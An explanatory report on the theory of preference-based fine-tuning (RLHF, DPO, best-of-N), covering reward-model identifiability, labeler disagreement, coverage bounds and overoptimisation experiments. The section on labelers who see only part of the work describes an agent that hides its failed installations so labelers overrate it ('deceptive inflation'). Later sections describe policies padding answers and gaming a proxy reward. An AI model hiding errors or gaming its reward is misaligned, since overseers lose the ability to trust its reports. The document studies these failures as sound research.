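# Can preference-based fine-tuning reach its reward model's optimum and surpass its demonstrations?

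## What preference-based fine-tuning optimises, and what it assumes

A large language model assigns probabilities to text. Given a prompt, it generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so it gives every possible answer some probability. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this rule for assigning probabilities to answers a policy. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token of a very large collection of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any document, but it often continues a question with something other than a good answer, so developers train it further in a stage called fine-tuning.

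Preference-based fine-tuning trains a policy using comparisons between answers. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and mark which they prefer, and developers adjust the policy to produce more answers of the preferred kind. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a reward model to predict the comparisons and then trains the policy to score well on it. People often use "RLHF" for the whole family of methods (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), but here it means only the two-stage method.

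Researchers developed RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to summarising text. OpenAI's InstructGPT models of 2022 extended it to following instructions in general. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, since updated) lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini among the systems trained with it. For mathematics and code, developers now also use rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether the final answer is correct or the tests pass. When no program can check the answer, the reward still has to come from somebody's judgment.

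A model that imitates human-written answers should be roughly as good as the people who wrote them, whereas a model trained towards a reward might do better. Whether to expect that depends on what the training optimises.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, and later pipelines are mostly variations on that procedure. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers. For each of about 13,000 training prompts, a labeler wrote a demonstration, an answer showing the desired behaviour. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 by maximum likelihood, adjusting the model's parameters to raise the probability of each demonstration. Wang and colleagues point out that this objective gives every token of every demonstration the same weight. The fine-tuned model is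 the reference policy, written π_ref.

Next, labelers ranked between four and nine model-generated answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. Most of the answers came from models trained only on demonstrations, and a smaller share came from models that had already gone through the later stage.

The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from the demonstration-trained model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a score. To connect scores with human choices, the method needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

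P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An advantage of one unit of reward means winning 73% of comparisons, and an advantage of two units means 88%. Training picks the parameters that make the labelers' recorded choices most probable, by minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over all pairs, where y_w is the answer the labeler preferred and y_l the one the labeler rejected. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences in score.

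The formula uses only the difference between answers' scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a given prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Because the zero point is therefore arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the main precursor of InstructGPT, used the same convention. If the tuned policy's answers average above zero, the reward model rates them above the demonstrations on average. This doesn't establish whether people would agree, which is the subject of most of what follows.

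### The policy objective and its optimum

In the last stage the developers train the policy, starting from the reference policy, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy π generates. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, and the weight β sets how strong that penalty is. The distance between the policies is measured by KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

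Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. A value of β means something only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. For a sense of common practice, *REBEL* (2024), a paper proposing an alternative training algorithm, used 0.05 for its baselines on summarising Reddit posts. (The main InstructGPT models also had a third term in their objective, which mixed in some pretraining to limit losses on standard benchmarks. The mathematics below leaves it out.)

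This objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, and with no approximation, one can rewrite it as

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π∗)

where

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is greatest, at zero, when π equals π∗. So π∗ is the best policy under this objective. It is the regularised optimum, and "the reward model's optimum" will mean this policy unless stated otherwise. The rewriting also puts a number on falling short, because any other policy loses exactly β times its KL divergence from π∗.

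Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, it cancels when one compares two of them:

π∗(y₁|x) / π∗(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

Ideal training therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds between two answers by a factor that depends only on β and the difference in reward. Under Bradley-Terry, when β = 1, this factor equals the odds that labelers prefer y₁ to y₂. If 73% of them prefer y₁, training multiplies the odds of y₁ over y₂ by 73/27, or about 2.7.

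### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one poor, one fair and one good. The reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | Poor (reward 0) | Fair (reward 1) | Good (reward 2) | Mean reward | KL from reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
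| Regularised optimum, β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Regularised optimum, β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.54 |
| Unconstrained optimum | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 |

At β = 1 the mean reward more than doubles, but the poor answer is still the most likely. The reference odds were 14 to 1 in favour of the poor answer over the good one, and a reward gap of 2 multiplies the good answer's odds by only e², about 7.4. At β = 0.25 the factor is e⁸, nearly 3,000, and the good answer is the most likely. As β falls from 1 to 0.25, the fair answer overtakes the poor one at about 0.97, and the good answer takes the lead at about 0.62.

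The unconstrained optimum drops the KL penalty and always gives the highest-scoring answer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) study the same problem in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, with a short list of options in place of a language model, and treat this optimum as the limit in which the penalty vanishes. The two optima are easy to confuse when asking whether training "reaches the optimum". Finding that a tuned model often writes answers that score poorly under its own reward model does not show that training failed, since at β = 1 a perfectly trained policy would write the worst answer 40% of the time.

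The formula also leaves any answer with reference probability zero at zero, whatever its reward and however small β is, because it only multiplies the reference probability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, notes that neural language models rarely give any sequence a probability of exactly zero, but that the probability can be astronomically small. In that case, practice differs from the formula. At β = 0.05, a reward advantage of 2.3 units is enough to cancel reference odds of 10²⁰ to 1 against an answer. The regularised optimum may then favour an answer that the reference policy would not produce in any feasible number of samples.

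### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

Nobody can compute π∗ directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Three procedures stand in for it.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a general reinforcement-learning algorithm and the usual second stage of RLHF. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the finished answer, and the program subtracts from that score β times the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the policy and under the reference. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers that scored better than expected more likely, limiting the size of each change. InstructGPT's PPO stage used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. PPO needs a lot of memory because, by Wang and colleagues' count, it holds four models at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that predicts the reward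 to expect.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reads the closed form backwards. If a policy π is optimal for some reward, then that reward must be β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and one can put the policy itself into the reward-model loss:

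−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with their relative probability under the reference policy. The effect is strongest on pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no new answers during training. Its derivation starts from the same objective as RLHF, but the two can end at different policies if the assumptions behind the derivation fail.

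Best-of-N samples N answers from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. This procedure also defines a policy. If F(y) is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower, then best-of-N returns y with probability exactly F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ, provided no two different answers have the same score.

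Researchers long took the KL divergence of this policy from the reference to be

log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the expression is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers. However large N becomes, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows forever. The bound is close when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the N samples, as with long free-form text. It is loose when a few answers carry most of the probability. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, obtained the same bound by another route and showed that best-of-N improves the reward on average.

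The bound is loose in the three-answer example. Best-of-4 gives the poor, fair and good answers probabilities of about 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19. Its mean reward is 0.95 and its true divergence is 0.46 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula. A regularised optimum with the same divergence (β of about 0.76) has a mean reward of 0.99, so best-of-N comes close to the regularised optimum here but doesn't match it. Because best-of-N needs no training run, experimenters often use it to study a reward model without the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

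### Why a reward can lead past the demonstrations

The maximum-likelihood objective is highest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training answers, with good and bad answers in their original proportions. Suppose the demonstrators write the poor, fair and good answers with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A perfect imitator then writes the good answer one time in twenty, and its mean reward is 0.35, the same as theirs. More demonstrations from the same people would only help the model match those proportions more exactly. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which developers want the model to know about but not to assert in half of its answers.

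Stiennon and colleagues add two further problems. The likelihood objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms. And a model generating text has to continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes, whereas in training it only continued from human ones. A model trained to imitate may therefore perform somewhat worse than its demonstrators. It may also perform somewhat better, although nothing in the objective pushes it to do so. For instance, always choosing the model's most likely continuation may filter out some of the carelessness that varies from person to person.

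The regularised optimum's average reward is higher than the reference policy's by at least β times the KL divergence between them. Otherwise the reference policy, which incurs no penalty, would score higher on the objective. Much of the gain can come from making the demonstrators' best work typical, as happens to the good answer in the table. Some of it can come from answers that no demonstrator would have written but that the pretrained model can produce. Labelers only have to recognise such an answer as better than another, which for many tasks is easier than writing it.

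But the guarantee compares the optimum with the reference policy, which is an imperfect copy of the demonstrations. To surpass the demonstrations, the tuned policy first has to make up for whatever the imitation lost. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study, labelers preferred a demonstration-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones 43% of the time. For a preference-tuned model a tenth of its size, the figure was 61%.

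### Elicitation, generalisation and optimisation

All of this concerns the learned reward. To get from there to answers that people actually find better, three things have to hold.

Elicitation is the condition that the labelers' comparisons express what people want. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and that labelers may misjudge what a prompt's author meant. They told labelers to put helpfulness first in the training comparisons, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project that produced summaries the labelers thought were good but the researchers thought were fairly poor. A reward model that predicted such labels perfectly would reproduce the labelers'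 mistake.

Generalisation is the condition that the reward model still scores new prompts and answers correctly, including the answers that the tuned policy comes to write. This is hard to satisfy because optimisation changes which answers the reward model has to score. Zhao gives the example of length. Labelers often prefer the more detailed of two answers because the terse one left something out, so the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy then learns to pad. In the three-answer example, suppose that the score of 2 for the rare answer is an error and that its true value to people is −1. The reference policy then has a true mean of 0.20. The regularised optimum at β = 0.25, which puts 91% of its probability on that answer, has a true mean of −0.83, although its measured reward is more than five times higher than the reference policy's. Overoptimisation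 is when the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) were still refining the laws in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

The optimisation condition is that training reaches π∗, the policy that maximises the learned reward minus the KL penalty. The closed form specifies π∗ but does not guarantee that training will reach it. PPO learns only from answers that the policy samples, so it may never encounter a very good answer that is also very rare. The same parameters have to serve all prompts, and perhaps no setting of them reproduces π∗ on every prompt. Training may also end before the policy reaches π∗, because the budget runs out or the developers decide to stop.

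If all three conditions hold, the tuned policy is better than its reference policy by people's own standards, and it is also better than the demonstrations if the gain outweighs what imitation lost. Optimisation need not be complete, since a policy partway to the optimum may already surpass the demonstrations. Stopping short of the optimum can even help. With the mistaken score in the example, a policy that got only as far as the β = 1 optimum would have a true mean of 0.18, slightly below where it started, while full optimisation at β = 0.25 would lower it to −0.83. A good final result is therefore weak evidence that training reached the reward model's optimum, and a bad one does not by itself show which of the conditions failed.

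## Theory: do comparisons yield the right reward?

If labelers choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, enough comparisons reveal the reward. The difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) is the log-odds of the share of labelers who prefer y₁ to y₂, so anyone who knows that share exactly can calculate the difference. If one answer's reward is set to zero, comparisons with that answer determine the rewards of all the others. Labelers don't need to compare every pair, because adding the difference between A and B to the difference between B and C gives the difference between A and C.

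*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general version, credited to Skalse and colleagues, in which the choice probabilities for all pairs determine the rewards up to one additive constant. Labelers of language models compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has a separate unknown constant. These constants don't affect π∗, which depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt. Under Bradley-Terry, unlimited comparisons therefore determine the regularised optimum exactly.

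Recovering the reward from comparisons depends on labelers being inconsistent. If they always picked the better answer, every preference would be 0% or 100%, and the comparisons would give the order of the answers but not the differences in reward between them. The order is enough to find the unconstrained optimum, which depends only on the top answer. Finding the regularised optimum also requires the differences, because they are weighed against reference probabilities.

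### Labelers who see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues study what happens when the policy does things that labelers cannot observe, such as running commands or reading web pages. In their model, a labeler sees an observation, for example a log file, and assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced it. The labeler then compares the expected rewards under these probabilities, with the usual Bradley-Terry noise. Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as if labelers had seen everything. With unlimited data, its reward model therefore learns how good each piece of work looks to labelers, and the policy that maximises this reward produces the work that looks best to them.

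In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's computing toolkit, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. If a log shows only the driver, the agent may have stopped there or may have failed to install CUDA and hidden the failure. Suppose labelers consider these equally likely.

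| What happened | True total | Total that labelers expect from the log |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 |

If half of all attempts succeed, an agent that leaves errors visible earns 3.5 on average and appears to earn the same. An agent that hides them earns 3.0 but appears to earn 4.5, so a policy that maximizes the learned reward hides its errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which they define as occurring when, compared with a truly optimal policy, a policy looks better to labelers and they overestimate its work by more on average (here by 1.5 instead of 0).

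Making labelers more suspicious fixes this example only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above five in six. Suspicion can also produce the opposite failure. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten and labelers are 90% sure that a driver-only log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after the driver, for a total of 1, but labelers estimate it at −4.4. Attempting CUDA with errors visible is worth −2.5, and labelers estimate it correctly, so RLHF selects it. The agent then makes an attempt that will probably fail, because the log shows labelers that no failure is hidden. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the policy gives up true reward to reduce how much labelers underestimate it.

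Lang and colleagues' main theorem covers cases in which what happened fully determines what labelers observe. In these cases, a policy that is optimal only for the learned reward must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is optimal only for the true reward. They argue that the same holds for DPO, since it fits the same comparisons.

The theorem describes what failure looks like but doesn't give its probability. The CUDA example proves that failure can occur over a wide range of labeler beliefs. How likely it is in practice depends on how much of the work labelers miss and what they assume about the missing part, which only studies of labelers can measure. The problem doesn't arise when an answer is short enough for the labeler to read and check in full.

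Could developers correct for what labelers cannot see? Lang and colleagues suppose that the developers know the labelers' beliefs exactly and put them into the reward model's loss. Comparisons then determine the true totals up to a constant, plus any function that meets both of these conditions:

- For every possible observation, its average under the labelers' beliefs is zero, so adding it changes no comparison.
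- It is a sum of rewards for the individual states that the agent passes through, as the true total is.

The ambiguity vanishes exactly when the only such function is zero. It remains in the CUDA example, where a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Comparisons therefore fix only a weighted average of the rewards for those two cases, and a learner could give suppression an arbitrarily high reward without contradicting any label. The ambiguity vanishes in a companion example, where the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log is the same as if the agent had stopped after Python. The unambiguous logs provide enough information about the rewards of individual states to calculate the total for stopping after Python, and the labelers' average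 for the ambiguous log then gives the total for a silent success.

Much of this depends on the second condition. A reward model that can give each whole answer any score doesn't have to build that score from parts. If two answers look identical to labelers but rest on different hidden work, no one can tell them apart from the comparisons, even knowing the labelers' beliefs.

Lang and colleagues also prove that, where the ambiguity vanishes, small mistakes about labelers' beliefs cause only small mistakes in the learned reward. They tested the correction in four simulated settings. Ordinary RLHF missed the optimal policy in all four. The corrected version found it in three, but in one of those the theory still predicted ambiguity, and they attribute that success to luck. The simulated labelers' beliefs were known, whereas developers working with real labelers would first have to find out what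 each one believes.

### Labelers who differ

Comparisons can mislead even if every labeler sees everything. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the labeler's identity, the criterion the labeler applied, and random error from fatigue.

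A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

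The proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where the derivative with respect to each answer's score is zero. This means that an answer's predicted wins, summed over its opponents, equal its actual wins. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher score. The theorem also allows for a small penalty on large scores, which does not change the order.

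Their counterexample has three answers and labelers with different tastes. The last column gives each answer's average win rate against the other two.

| Answer | Value to 60% of labelers | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

A is worth 6 on average and B is worth 2.8, and 60% of labelers prefer A to B. But B beats C 90% of the time, while A beats C only 60% of the time, so B wins more often overall. The fitted scores put B about 0.15 above A, which implies that 54% of labelers would choose B over A, when only 40% do. A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer therefore gives B. If labelers had never seen C, the same loss would have ranked A first, so the top-ranked answer can depend on which inferior alternatives are in the data.

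This failure does not always occur. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if deviations from the average are independent and have the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. Deviations caused by ordinary carelessness might meet this condition, but those caused by a group of people who all care intensely about one sort of answer do not. Even when the condition holds, the proof guarantees only the order of the answers, so the learned differences in utility between them may be somewhat off, and so may the regularised optimum, which depends on those differences.

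A better loss function cannot fix this in general. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. If answer B is worth 3 to half of the labelers and −1 to the rest, it is better than A on average. If B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, it is worse than A on average. In both cases labelers split evenly, however many the developers ask. No method that uses only the comparisons can distinguish these cases, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Bradley-Terry estimates the strength of a preference from the rate of disagreement, which works when disagreement is noise around a shared opinion but fails when people want different things.

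Whether the Borda ranking is the wrong one depends partly on values. Average utility gives more influence to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that catering to them could be dangerous. They also note that Borda voting is known to let participants gain by misreporting their preferences.

Their evidence from language models is from 2023 and uses partly artificial data. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) on comparisons of helpfulness, of harmlessness, or of both mixed together. They then tested these models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a model. The helpfulness reward model preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of pairs, the harmlessness one in 3.7%, and the mixed one in 25.1%. In the original data, the type of prompt revealed which criterion the labeler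 had used, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion to hide this. The experiment shows that unrecorded criteria can change which answers a reward model prefers, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in an ordinary dataset.

As a remedy, they also tested a reward model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. Ranking answers by the low end of that range cut one version's harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

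### Why a low average error is not enough

Even if elicitation succeeds and the comparisons express the true reward, developers have only finitely many of them, and the reward model fitted to them will contain errors. Developers can test the reward model on fresh comparisons of the same kind, but this only measures its average accuracy on answers from the reference policy, or from whichever models supplied the data. Optimisation selects for answers with high scores, which can result from good answers or from errors in the reward model.

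Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove an inequality that shows how far the two averages can come apart. With rewards between 0 and 1, and for any policy π,

|average learned reward − average true reward| ≤ C(π) · √L

L is the reward model's mean squared error on its training data. C(π), the coverage coefficient, measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those data. It is the root mean square, over the training data, of the ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data. It equals 1 if the two distributions match, and grows quickly when the policy concentrates on answers that are rare in the data. The proof rewrites the policy's average error as the average, over the training data, of the error times this ratio, and then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

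A single overrated answer can reach this bound. Suppose the reference policy, which also supplied the training data, gives a bad answer with probability 0.0001. The answer is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 1. All other answers are worth 0.5, and the reward model scores them correctly. The mean squared error is 0.0001 and its square root is 0.01, so the reward model looks very accurate. Ten thousand test comparisons would include the bad answer only about twice.

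| Policy | Share of the overrated answer | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | C(π) | Largest gap the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Regularised optimum, β = 0.1 | 1.5% | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.02 |
| Regularised optimum, β = 0.05 | 69% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 69 | 0.69 |
| Unconstrained optimum | 100% | 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty keeps the bad answer's probability low. Halving β squares the factor by which its odds rise, from about 150 to about 22,000, and makes it the most likely answer. The true reward then falls by two thirds. Regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward, rises from almost zero to 0.5 at the unconstrained optimum, even though the reward model and its test error stay the same.

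The example shows that low average error permits high regret, but not that a typical reward model has errors of this kind, and the inequality is a worst case. There is still some reason to expect such errors. Nearly every particular long answer is rare, and InstructGPT's labelers ranked at most nine answers per prompt, so the reward model has to extrapolate to almost everything a policy could write. The highest score in a very large set of extrapolated scores tends to be an overestimate. However, a rare text may share all its relevant features with common ones, and a reward model may then score it accurately. The coverage coefficient treats every text as separate, so it doesn't account for this similarity.

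### Pessimistic rewards

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and answer, as it would be if developers trained only the reward model's last layer. If labelers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the maximum-likelihood weights approach the true ones, with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. But this error is an average weighted by the data, so it can be small even if the weights are far off for features on which the compared answers rarely differed.

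A simplified case shows how this can ruin a policy. Suppose answer A is worth 1, and B and C are worth 0. Labelers compare A with B thousands of times but compare C with A only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning. If C wins, the likelihood keeps rising as C's score rises, so the fit gives C the highest score the analyst allows. A policy that picks the top-scoring answer then always gives C. Further comparisons of A with B do not correct the mistake.

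Zhu and colleagues prove that, for some problem with only four answers, this greedy policy falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however large the number of comparisons, n. On the same problem, the shortfall of a pessimistic rule shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. This rule scores each policy under the least favorable weights that are reasonably compatible with the data, then picks the policy with the highest score. In the simplified case it picks A, because thousands of comparisons establish A's lead over B, while C's single win is compatible with C being poor.

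Pessimism requires the comparisons to cover only a good policy. They must contain enough information to estimate that policy's value accurately, but they can leave bad answers unexplored because a pessimistic learner avoids those. The guarantee also holds with any other policy as the benchmark instead of the best one. A pessimistic learner is therefore at worst slightly below the policy that wrote the demonstrations, provided that the comparisons cover that policy well, and it surpasses the demonstrations if the comparisons also cover something sufficiently better. It isn't guaranteed to find an excellent answer about which the data contain no information. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems of this kind.

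The negative result shows that maximum likelihood can fail on one four-answer problem, and nothing in the proof suggests that this problem resembles ordinary preference data. It also concerns the unconstrained optimum. The positive result for the pessimistic rule is stronger because it holds for every problem that meets the assumptions, but developers cannot run that rule directly on a reward model that is a full neural network.

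Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT has a similar effect by keeping the policy near familiar answers. The effect is only partly similar, because the penalty depends on how improbable an answer was under the reference policy. It therefore discourages a rare answer that labelers have tested thoroughly as much as an equally rare one that nobody has looked at.

### What the 2026 bounds require

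The inequality with C(π) is part of a larger result by Tang and colleagues. They compare a policy's measured objective, which uses the learned reward on a sample of prompts and answers, with its true objective, which uses the true reward over all prompts. They prove that, with high probability, the gap between the two is at most the sum of three errors.

**Sampling error.** Developers measure the objective on n prompts with K answers each. The error is at most

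(1 + 2βτ) · (√(log(4/δ) / 2n) + √(log(4/δ) / 2nK))

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The threshold τ comes from a common practice called clipping. Developers estimate the KL penalty from log(π/π_ref) on sampled answers, and to stop a few extreme values from dominating they cut off anything beyond ±τ. With 10,000 prompts, one answer per prompt, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and δ = 0.05, this error is at most 0.06 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. More prompts shrink both square roots, whereas more answers per prompt shrink only the second. If developers use the same sample to choose among M saved versions of the policy, log M enters under the square roots, which is a modest cost.

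The **reward-shift error** is again C(π)·√L. The coefficient C(π) is at most the product of two factors. One accounts for the difference between the labelers' prompts and the prompts the policy receives in use, and the other for the difference between the answers in the training data and the policy's own.

**Clipping error.** Clipping extreme log-ratios changes the penalty, which introduces an error of at most β times the average amount clipped. No amount of data removes this error. Raising τ reduces it but increases the sampling error.

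The whole bound is small, then, only if developers have many prompts, few extreme log-ratios, an accurate reward model and a policy that stays close to the data behind that reward model. The last two are the hard part because the coefficient can become very large. For the regularised optimum, with comparisons drawn from the reference policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the answer factor can reach cosh(1/(2β)), which is 1.13 at β = 1, 74 at β = 0.1 and about 11,000 at β = 0.05. In the worst case at β = 0.05, the reward model's root-mean-square error would have to be below 0.0001 for the bound to rule out a gap of 1, which is the whole range of the reward.

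Such a large bound allows for a large error but does not predict one. The result therefore shows when RLHF is safe from reward shift, but not how often it goes wrong elsewhere. Developers also can't readily check the conditions, because pairwise labels do not directly reveal the mean squared error L. Part of L may be harmless, since an error that is the same for all answers to a prompt adds to L but does not change the optimum. The bound limits the gap between a policy's measured and true value. Limiting the policy's regret also requires bounding the same gap for the best policy and how far training stopped short of the optimum.

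Tang and colleagues conclude that developers should reduce the coefficient by collecting comparisons on answers close to those the tuned policy writes. A cheaper option is to weight existing comparisons by their relevance to the current policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an error bound for a reward model trained this way. But reweighting can't supply information about answers that no labeler has compared.

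*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) analyses how to collect new comparisons. In its procedure, people compare the behaviour of the reference policy with that of the optimal policy for the current learned reward, and the reward is then corrected. A labeler would soon see an overrated answer like the one in the table, because the optimised policy produces it constantly. The total regret over all rounds stays within a constant factor of the bound for an earlier method that seeks out the most informative pairs. This holds if the reward is linear in known features, if both policies could still be optimal given the data so far, and if comparing them is nearly as informative as comparing any other pair. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the optimal policy for each corrected reward, which the paper acknowledges may not happen in practice.

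## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Experiments are needed to measure how often optimisation against a learned reward goes wrong, because worst-case bounds do not show this. Using human judges is expensive, because they would have to judge new answers at every stage of optimisation, and enough of them to detect small changes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead use a large reward model, called the gold model, to label pairs of answers. They train a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, optimise against the proxy, and score the results with both models to measure the gap between the learned reward and the true one.

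These experiments isolate the reward model's generalisation. The same function provides the labels and later judges the results, so elicitation of the true preferences succeeds by design. Whether training reaches the optimum also matters little, because the researchers compare the gold reward with the proxy reward the policy has reached so far. If the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, the proxy is scoring the new answers wrongly.

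### The rise and fall of the gold reward

The 2022 study used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as its gold model. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The policy was a GPT-3 model, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers and always marked the higher-scoring answer as better, so the labels contain no noise. The gold scores are on a scale where the reference policy averages 0.

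One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Best-of-1,000 returned a remark about tornadoes. Its proxy score was higher (0.90, compared with 0.23 for "A sponge"), but its gold score was −0.34.

Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. The gold reward rises, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy reward continues upward. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, these formulas fit the gold reward:

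best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

(The paper calls these coefficients α and β, but this report uses β only for the weight on the KL penalty.) The coefficient a measures how much gold reward each unit of distance adds, and b measures how quickly that gain shrinks as distance grows. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-N, it is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d.

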